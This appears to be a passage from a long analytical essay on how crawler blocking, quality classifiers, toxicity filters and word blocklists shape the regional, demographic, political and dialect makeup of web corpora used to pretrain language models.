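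The paper gives two other accounts of the same trend. In one, the combined share of left- and right-wing hyperpartisan domains rises from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. In the other, which compares the periods before and after 2023, left-wing hyperpartisan domains grow by 54.6% and right-wing ones by 43.5%, while balanced domains shrink by 11.3%. If those groups make up the whole, the hyperpartisan share must have risen from roughly a fifth to somewhat over a quarter. All three accounts show an increase, but its size ranges from about three percentage points to nine.

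In the audience-based figures, "hyperpartisan" describes who shares a site, regardless of what the site publishes. The word pairs that distinguish the left-wing group from balanced sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. Those for the right-wing group include "Jesus" with "God". The category evidently includes university and church pages as well as partisan news, so more university or church pages would raise the hyperpartisan share.

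Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change, and Common Crawl's composition also shifts for other reasons. According to Common Crawl, addresses ending in .uk fell from 2.38% of its pages in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023, then recovered to 2.09% in 2024, while AI blocking was still spreading. A comparison of two releases can easily pick up such a swing.

One result is evidence against a general decline in the quality of web text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 10,000 passages from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the model behind FineWeb-Edu. The share of text that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But text that scores well, such as a chemistry worksheet, may add nothing to a corpus's coverage of politics.

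Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove the text it has already collected. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. A corpus that combines many years of snapshots will therefore change more slowly than the blocking rates suggest. Licensing can also restore access to blocked text. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. A company with licensing contracts may train on articles that are missing from every open corpus.

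This work did not include training a model, so the effect of blocking on a model's values is unknown. It may be small, because highly rated news sources made up less than half a percent of FineWeb even in 2020. Dolma 3 also has more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, even though right-leaning outlets block least. A data ablation that left out the blocking outlets' articles would measure the effect directly.

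### Regions and cultural topics

Regional differences are much larger than any that blocking has produced. In Common Crawl's 2026 counts, European country domains supplied 29.70% of pages, Asian ones 8.89%, South American ones 2.97% and African ones 0.61%. European domains thus supplied almost 50 times as many pages as African ones, although Africa has about twice as many people. These counts miss African sites that use .com addresses, and 45% of all pages are on .com or .net domains.

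Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to link more of the text to a region. They looked for signs of a region, such as a country ending or a language code, in the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. They found such a sign for 25.61% of the documents. They also grouped samples of the text into topics and assigned each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, artefacts and values.

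All 266 combinations of category and world region had at least 50 documents, a very low bar for a collection of this size. The amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. The range was wider for single languages. British English had 1.33 billion documents, Bosnian in Bosnia had 3.0 million, and Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

The region labels are rough. British English is the largest labeled group, probably because most American sites use .com and give no sign of their region. Even the highest-confidence labels matched the page's declared locale only 41.4% of the time. The cultural category labels are less accurate. Two people who sorted the same 100 topics often disagreed, and the automatic label matched their agreed answer on only 22.4% of the 85 topics where they could settle on one. The differences in volume are too large for these errors to explain, but finer claims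 about which region produces more text about values are not reliable.

A count of documents can also overstate how varied a region's sources are. In 34% of the language-region combinations that the team studied for topics, more than half of the documents came from a single domain. In 83 combinations, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated text. A model trained on such pages may learn the local language but pick up the opinions of people who live elsewhere.

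## How quality filters choose between writers, places and subjects

Quality filters remove far more text than blocking crawlers does. The filters for DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu each keep roughly a tenth of their input. When a filter removes this much text, even a modest difference in scores between two kinds of page can change how much of each a model is trained on.

### Three ways to score a page

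OpenAI built the most closely studied of these filters for its 2020 model GPT-3. As Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the team trained a simple classifier to tell reference texts from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, using the words on each page. The reference texts included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The classifier gives every page a score between 0 and 1. The paper then gives this rule for keeping a page, with α set to 9:

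np.random.pareto(α) > 1 − score

The left side draws a random number using NumPy, a library for the programming language Python. According to the library's documentation, the draws start at zero and have density α/(1 + x)^(α+1). The chance that a draw exceeds 1 − score is the integral of this density from 1 − score upwards, so

P(keep) = (2 − score)^(−α)

| Score | Chance of survival, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of survival, α = 3 (The Pile) |
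|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Brown and colleagues intended the random draw to let in a few pages that look nothing like the reference texts. Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to the Common Crawl part of The Pile, but chose α = 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed. With their classifier, that setting keeps 23.9% of the crawl, while GPT-3's setting of α = 9 would keep 6.0%. A page scoring 0.3 is about 24 times as likely to be kept with α = 3 as with α = 9.

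The DCLM filter, which has no random draw, uses a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples were instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection, and half were questions from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five, each joined to its top-voted answer. A thread qualified only if it had at least three comments and its top answer had a score of at least five. Reddit users therefore influence this filter too, through their votes for explanations rather than links.

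For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues wrote a marking scheme and had Llama 3, a large language model, apply it to a sample of pages. The scheme awards up to five points for usefulness in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page gets the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and the third for introducing concepts relevant to school curricula. Running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict these marks. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, note that the smaller model can take in only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. A page usually needs at least 3 points to pass. A blog post arguing for a rent cap would probably fail, while a lesson on how price controls work might pass.

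Whoever picks a quality filter's examples or writes its marking scheme decides what counts as good text. Li and colleagues measured the effect of the examples by changing only the good ones given to a classifier, then training a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages each version selected. On their set of 22 tasks, the model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, 37.5 when they came from an approximation of GPT-3's mix, and 41.0 when they came from instructions and forum answers. The three classifiers must have picked substantially different pages from the same pool.

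### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied whose writing the GPT-3 filter lets through. They needed text with known origins, so they used 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. They rebuilt the filter from its published description, scored every article, and used each school's location to match its average score with census and education data. The main analysis covered 968 schools.

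Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places, scored higher. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. The average score was one percentage point higher where the rural share of the county's population was 14 points lower, where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, where homes cost twice as much, or where the school had four times as many students. Articles from public schools scored 1.5 points higher than those from private schools.

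The differences add up when one place has several of these advantages. For example, one school might be in a county that is 10% rural, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a county that is 80% rural, in an area where 20% do. If the first school also has four times as many students and local homes cost four times as much, the model predicts a gap of about 10 points. Under GPT-3's rule, a 10-point gap roughly doubles a page's chance of survival, from 19% to 42% when the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and from 0.8% to 1.5% when it rises from 0.3 to 0.4. But all these factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the newspapers are not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

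Subject matter had a larger effect than place. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The comparison of schools did not adjust for topic, so some of the difference between places may come from what students in each place write about.

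Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with human judgements of quality. They found that scores did not differ significantly between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those rated unreliable. One article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93, which gives it a 54% chance of being kept. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation with the examiners' scores was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended much more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on guided tours averaged 0.05. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction. The filter evidently measures resemblance to its reference texts, which has little to do with accuracy or skill.

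### Occupations, topics and regions

School newspapers are a narrow genre. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered far more of the web by using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page describing their creators. They paired each about page with another page from the same site and used software to extract the creator's interests, occupation and country. They then ran ten filters on the paired pages: five learned quality filters, one set of rules about form, and four programs that identify English.

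For the learned quality filters, the team looked at which groups appeared most often in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of pages. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in each tenth.

| Reference text for the filter | Occupations and roles most often in the top tenth | Occupations and roles most often in the lowest tenth |
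|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

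Which writers and topics a quality filter favors depends on its reference text. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter put 27% of pages from news and media sites in its top tenth and 18% of pages from cleaning services in its bottom tenth. Of the people who called themselves "momma" on their sites, 20% had pages in the Wikipedia filter's bottom tenth.

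Quality filters' scores only partly follow social status. Lucy and colleagues found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower with all five learned quality filters, but they found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Many of the organisations were shops, whose pages tend to be short and repetitive.

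Two filters with the same reference text can still score topics differently. The fifth learned quality filter, like the Wikipedia classifier, uses Wikipedia as its reference, but it follows the method of *CCNet* (2019), which scores a page by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. The two filters' topic scores had a correlation of only 0.38.

Pages from Asia scored poorly on several filters, including those that identify English. One of these, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from a site associated with Northern Europe, even though another program had already labelled all the pages as English. Topic explains part of this, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a cluster about equipment and product quality. But with topic and length held constant, Asia still had the lowest scores of any region on all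 four language-identification programs. Some of the pages included a translation of their English text, and some had foreign names that the programs misidentified as another language. A language filter can therefore remove an Asian company's English page before any quality filter scores it.

### What audits of current classifiers have found

Both of these studies tested filters older than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and some of the preferences they found may have reversed. News, for example, was one of the GPT-3 filter's highest-scoring topics, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a classifier built to DCLM's recipe had learned to treat news articles as low quality. The paper looked at pages with extreme scores from that classifier and found that many with a score of zero were well-written and informative. This evidence comes from individual cases, so it doesn't show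 how much news DCLM filters out.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a formula that explains how this can happen. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and web pages gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of such a page in the two sets. Suppose news makes up 1% of the reference examples and 4% of ordinary web pages. If the classifier recognises nothing about a page except that it is news, the score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, however good the reporting is. If step-by-step explanations make up 30% of the examples and 2% of the web, they score 0.94. A common kind of page can do badly simply because there is already a lot of it on the web.

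Style also affects the scores that current classifiers give. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from 2 or below to a passing score. The shares were 5% and just over 7% for two similar classifiers from Nvidia. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas tested, but subjects such as science scored much higher than others both before and after rewriting.

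Part of this effect is intended, because FineWeb-Edu's scoring scheme gives a point for clear and consistent writing. The Llama model's scores also seem too high, since students who rated 100 pages using the same scheme gave 0.77 points less on average. But the researchers chose these pages because their scores jumped after rewriting, so the typical error may be smaller.

*GneissWeb*, a 2025 dataset, reuses DCLM's classifier alongside one of its own, so the forum answers used to train DCLM's classifier also help select GneissWeb's pages. The recent audits measure style and subject, but they do not match scores to census data or to writers' descriptions of themselves. It is therefore unknown whether current classifiers favour the same places and occupations as the older ones.

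### English standards in other languages

Several teams have carried FineWeb-Edu's marking scheme into other languages with few changes. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds only a mention of the language to the scheme. A Hindi version in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) and the Portuguese version in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) still refer to school curricula and grade school. The Portuguese version also gives the lowest mark to very short or sexually explicit text. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) combines the original scheme with separate scores for coherence and information.

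Quality filtering sometimes improves test accuracy only slightly. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an Arabic model trained on deduplicated text answered 34.03% of test questions correctly. Filtering with an educational classifier raised this to 34.70%, and a simpler word-based classifier raised it to 34.29%. These accuracies don't show which Arabic writers or subjects each filter removed. A religious commentary or a family history may matter a lot to Arabic readers but score low on relevance to the school curriculum.

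Other multilingual projects choose their own quality standards, which likewise depend on whoever supplies them. *Gaperon*, a 2025 project for French and English, marks pages as low, medium or high quality using criteria that include correct grammar, which presumably counts against informal writing. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists 3.57 million examples for Sesotho, a southern African language, and all but 658 come from a single collection.

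Human raters do not fully agree on quality either. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), the ratings for a document differed by at most one point in just over 60% of cases and by at most two points in 86%. The paper describes this as strong agreement, but two points on FineWeb-Edu's scale could separate a 2, which fails, from a 4, which passes.

### Whether better benchmark scores answer the criticism

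The main defence of quality filters is that they produce more capable models, and the gains can be large. With the better of two training set-ups, Li and colleagues found that filtering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on their 22 tasks from 39.7 to 44.1. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, rose from 25.5% to 38.3%. Leaked test questions don't explain the result, because in a longer run the model scored slightly higher when text matching MMLU questions was removed from the training data (52.7%) than when it was left in (51.8%). Other obvious measures of quality did worse. Selecting sites by how well linked they are, for example, gave lower scores than not selecting at all.

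The size of a gain depends on how the test is scored. DCLM's model beat FineWeb-Edu's by close to 10 points on MMLU when Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When they compared the probabilities of the full answers, the two models did about equally well.

These results show that the selected pages help models pass exams, which is partly what the filters select for. FineWeb-Edu's scheme rewards school-level material, and ARC, a standard benchmark, consists of science questions from school exams. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this connection with models of 350 million parameters. Of the reference texts they tried, the ARC questions themselves gave the best ARC score. With most of the others, stricter filtering improved the ARC score, but beyond a certain point it made the model worse at predicting the reference texts it was supposed to imitate. *Language Models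 Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further and ranks pages directly by their similarity to benchmark questions.

The defence justifies filtering for general knowledge but does not address the complaint about whose writing is removed. A model could gain 13 points on MMLU while learning less about rural life, and its MMLU score would show only the gain. Li and colleagues' wider set of 53 tasks includes tests of social bias, but these carry little weight in an average of so many tasks.

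The criticism also has limits. Much of what the filters remove is advertising or lists of products, and losing most home inspectors' websites may do a model no harm. An unfiltered crawl doesn't represent people equally either. The stronger criticism is that developers can probably get much of the benefit of filtering while skewing the data less. Dolma 3 ranks documents within each topic, which prevents a classifier from removing a whole subject, although the classifier could still favour a particular style within it. Developers could also filter less strictly. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that filtering too strictly with GPT-3's rule lowered benchmark scores.

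### Political ideology

None of these audits directly tests whether a quality filter favours left-wing or right-wing text. The closest is an additional analysis in which Gururangan and colleagues included each county's vote in the 2016 presidential election. A Republican vote share 10 points higher was associated with a quality score 1.1 points lower, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. But vote share measures the politics of the county rather than of the articles, and most articles in a school newspaper have no discernible ideology. The researchers considered wealth and geography more plausible explanations than parents' politics, and left vote share out of their main model.

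Quality filters may affect the political balance of training data. WebText depends on what Reddit users share, and in 2016, 43% of those users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite. But Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning text outweighs right-leaning text by similar margins in RefinedWeb, which did not use a learned quality filter, and in Dolma 3, which did. The two corpora differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the filter's effect.

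A direct audit of a quality filter would label pages by political stance, score them all with the same classifier, and compare how many left-leaning and right-leaning pages pass on each topic. Nobody appears to have published one. It would cost little, since the FineWeb-Edu classifier is public and the audit would not require training a language model.

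## What toxicity filters and word blocklists remove

Quality filters are poor at removing abuse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) rebuilt a GPT-3-style quality filter, using pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. It kept 55% of the sentences they tested, but 69% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful. Developers who want to remove slurs, threats and pornography from a corpus therefore add separate filters, which also remove a lot of text that few readers would call toxic.

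### How the filters decide

The simplest filter is a site blocklist like RefinedWeb's. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses the UT1 blocklist to identify adult pages in OSCAR, a public web corpus. Schools use UT1 to control internet access, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Because this kind of filter checks only a page's address, it misses hateful posts on unlisted sites.

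A word blocklist checks text only for matching words. C4's list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which had made it to keep certain words out of search suggestions and recommendations. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective and says it was guided by the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" If the list is too broad, a Shutterstock customer misses a search suggestion. C4, however, loses every page that contains a listed word, regardless of what the word means there. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found many uses of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, all referring to a female dog or another animal.

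A classifier weighs all the words in a passage. For the first Dolma corpus, the Allen Institute trained two classifiers on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The comments came from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. According to *Dolma* (2024), one classifier looks for hate and the other for material that is "not safe for work", which is mostly sexual. Both use a fast method called fastText. In its simplest form, it gives each word x a learned weight w(x), averages the weights over the n words of a sentence, and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1:

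score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)

Word order doesn't affect this sum, so the classifier captures little about who is saying what about whom. "They are vermin" and "Nobody should say they are vermin" both contain "vermin", the word that counts most. Arnett and colleagues tested a classifier built for modern web text on their historical documents and found that it reacted to "fear", "army" and long runs of capital letters.

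The Dolma team removed only the sentences that scored above a threshold for toxicity. If a commenter on the earlier rent post calls a landlord an ass, C4's rule drops the whole page, while Dolma's drops at most that sentence. The team compared two thresholds by training models with 1.2 billion parameters. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter threshold generally led to better benchmark scores, but the team chose the looser one because they needed the text to reach their target size.

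Perspective, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, 29 of which used it to filter training data. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This standard suits a newspaper's comment section but is hard to apply to a novel or a court record. The people who rated the comments used to train Perspective followed a looser rule, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away.

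Perspective scores a short text without information about its author, its target or the conversation around it, so a threat gets the same score whether someone is making it or quoting it to the police. It also scores only the first 501 characters, perhaps 80 words, so a developer who submits a whole page gets a score for only the opening paragraph.

The scores are also easy to misread, because Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments in which half were toxic, and toxic text is much rarer on the web. Suppose a score of 0.8 means that a comment from the balanced set has an 80% chance of being toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of the text in a crawl is toxic, the odds fall to 4 × (1/99), so a passage with the same score has only about a 4% chance of being toxic.

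Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found that about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 moved the other way. So the same filter with the same threshold can produce different corpora in different years. After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rerun the filter, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives that date as the service's last day. Other filters will partly preserve its standards. The classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), for example, was trained on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's datasets, and its developers aimed to match Perspective's performance.

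### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues did the first detailed audit of such a filter in their study of C4. They sorted 100,000 of the documents that the word list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

The other 69% included some clusters of hate speech, and a cluster about gaming can include obscene pages. But the list was supposed to remove offensive language, and much of what it removed was on subjects a general-purpose model ought to know about.

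The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(removed | term) / P(removed) ]

The list removed 7.6% of all documents. A term has a PMI of zero if documents mentioning it were removed at that same rate, and a PMI of log 2 if the rate was twice as high. Terms for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", had the highest values, well above those for race and ethnicity. (The list also fell heavily on documents in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans.)

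"Lesbian" and "gay" are common labels on pornographic sites, so a high removal rate could be mostly intended. To check, the researchers read 50 removed documents containing each word. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were small, the true shares could plausibly be 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed documents with these words were therefore sexual or offensive. But C4 also lost a substantial amount of ordinary writing about gay people, and a model trained on it would learn about them from what remained.

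Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists. C4's blocklist was also far from thorough. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found terms from a different toxic-word list in only 0.01% of documents in the filtered C4, but a classifier found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75%. The second figure may be too high, because one wrongly flagged sentence is enough to count a document as toxic. A classifier that wrongly flagged three sentences in every thousand would flag about 6% of 20-sentence documents even if none were toxic.

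### Losses by gender and origin

C4 is unusually easy to audit. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for limiting harmful text into eight types, including word lists, site lists, toxicity classifiers and reliance on trusted sources. They found no method described in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Some other reports contained only a general statement, such as the reference in Google's Gemini report to safety filtering based on the company's policies. They also found that developers had become less open about their filters over time.

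They therefore ran seven filters themselves on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names in the text and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The "post-colonial" group includes people from former colonies and members of minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

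| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, score of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a public classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
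| Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, Reddit links as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Dolma's classifier and profanity-check removed much less overall, but their gaps between women and men were proportionally larger. Perspective removed mentions of each group at nearly the same rate, with a difference of four or five mentions per sample between Western women and Western men.

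The quality filters raised women's share of mentions, and by much more than the word list lowered it. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, C4's word list lowered this to 21.2%, while the filter based on Reddit links raised it to 24.7%. The Reddit-based filter removed nearly eight times as many mentions of Western women as the word list did, but it removed even more mentions of men. Using both would leave far fewer mentions of women than the crawl contained, but women would make up a higher share of the mentions that remained. An audit of the toxicity filter alone would therefore get the direction of the overall change in women's share wrong.

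Part of the word list's gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" moved into the top five. For men, the common occupations among removed mentions were much the same as in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing some of this material may do no harm. The list's effect on mentions of, say, female politicians could therefore be considerably smaller than 4.2%.

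Other removals are mistakes. The five Hatebase entries that matched most often included "married to" and "of white", which are common in biographies and descriptions. Filters also differ in what they flag. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, although both are meant to detect abusive language. So the choice of filter affects both how much objectionable text stays in the corpus and what kind.

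All these figures are for people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so they don't show how the filters treat text about everyone else.

### Transgender and Central American mentions

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, covers words for identities as well as names and reports much larger effects. The researchers ran four filters on sentences from the same Common Crawl snapshot. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender (non-transgender) ones.

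The 2026 figures come from a set of 72,659 sentences that, by the paper's description, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web. In the 2025 study, the same word list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions. Using only flagged sentences also makes the comparison between groups hard to interpret. If the word list flagged 2% of the mentions in each group, and the other filters flagged a further 2% of cisgender mentions but only 0.6% of transgender ones, the word list would account for 50% of the flagged cisgender mentions and 77% of the flagged transgender ones. Those shares are very close to the published figures, even though the word list in this example flagged both groups at the same rate.

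The description of the set is also inconsistent with the filters' rates. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four rates would add up to at least 100% in each group. They add up to 77% for cisgender mentions, so the calculation must have included some sentences that no filter flagged. The result is compatible with the word list disproportionately flagging text about transgender people, as it does text about gay people, but it doesn't establish the size of the disparity.

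The figures for Central America need a different explanation. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of these mentions, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%, the Reddit-trained classifier HateBERT 0.4% and Hatebase 0.2%. Three guardrails, programs that check what a finished assistant receives and writes, flagged between 65.9% and 98.7%. The paper's appendix reports these rates but not their cause or the number of sentences in the group.

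The pattern suggests that the flagged text is sexual. C4's list consists largely of sexual words, and guardrails also screen for sexual content. Slurs would have triggered Hatebase, and hateful text should have triggered the two classifiers more often. The United Nations scheme that the study uses counts Mexico as part of Central America, so pornographic or escort pages with "Mexican" in their listings could produce these numbers. The regional analysis rests on only 9,975 sentences, so a few websites with repetitive pages could dominate one region. The confidence intervals wouldn't reveal this, because they treat every sentence as independent. These figures therefore don't establish that the word list removes nearly all text about Central America.

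Stranisci and colleagues also had people check the filters' decisions, and these annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. This too is weaker evidence than it looks. The only annotators were two linguistics students on an internship, and the 500 sentences they read were chosen to include extra cases on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The sample therefore probably had a smaller share of blatant pornography and open hatred, which most systems catch, than the text that a filter removes in practice.

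The annotators also seem to have been reluctant to remove anything. They agreed with each other 85% of the time, and their kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.46:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Solving this gives a chance agreement of 72%, which two people would reach if each kept about 83% of the sentences. The annotators would evidently have kept most of the sample, flagged or not. The study still provides clear examples of error, such as Dolma's classifier flagging a sentence that explained how to examine the inside of a wart, which one annotator wanted to keep as health information.

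### The case for filtering, and what filters miss

Developers filter toxic text mainly because they expect a model trained on less abuse to produce less of it. In the Dolma experiments, filtering also improved scores on general benchmarks. Much of the text that filters remove is pornography, which is a poor source of information about women or gay people.

Arnett and colleagues also argue that removing text from the corpus is harder to undo than adding safeguards later, which matters for models whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its own chatbot can check each answer before a user sees it, but it can't do this when the model runs on someone else's computer. Users can also undo safety tuning. Arnett and colleagues point out that Meta released a guardrail with Llama 3.1 and that others quickly undid its effects.

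Filters miss much of what they are meant to catch, which weakens this argument. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge and may contain no offensive words. It also does worse in some languages than in others. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective also penalizes text that argues against hatred, and an early version scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Filtering a corpus this way could therefore remove replies to bigotry and leave in bigotry that is politely worded.

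Stranisci and colleagues estimated what the filters miss by running the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. One guardrail classed 2,948 of them, just over 1%, as toxic or as harmful in how they represent people. Some of these are surely false alarms, since the annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The filters also passed a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, though all three guardrails classed it as unsafe. If that example is typical, toxicity filters leave in the corpus most partisan argument that avoids crude language.

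Developers can also label or rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. Arnett and colleagues built a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of discrimination. They keep mildly toxic texts with a content warning and have a language model rewrite the worst ones. This suits their corpus, much of which dates from the 18th and 19th centuries and would be hard to replace. But they trained the classifier on labels from Llama 3.1 and checked those labels against a very small set of human ratings, and all the models they tried as labellers were overly sensitive to descriptions of violence. Rewriting also replaces the author's words with a modern model's version, so a base model trained on the result learns partly from an earlier assistant's judgements.

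## How corpora and filters treat dialect

Filters respond to how people write as well as what they write about. The best-studied case is African American Language (AAL), also called African American English. Its grammar has constructions that mainstream English lacks. An unchanging "be" marks a habit, so "He be driving" means he regularly drives. AAL speakers can also leave out "is" or "are", as in "He at home". A filter trained on edited prose may treat both constructions as mistakes.

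### How much AAL the corpora contain

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language (AAL). They used a classifier, built from tweets, that estimates which group's English a text most resembles, and counted every document for which AAL was the most likely match. For the largest corpora, they used samples.

| Corpus | Main filtering | Documents labelled AAL |
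|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very little | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules and a site blocklist | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and a word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Classifier trained on instructions and forum answers | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational value | 0.0009% |

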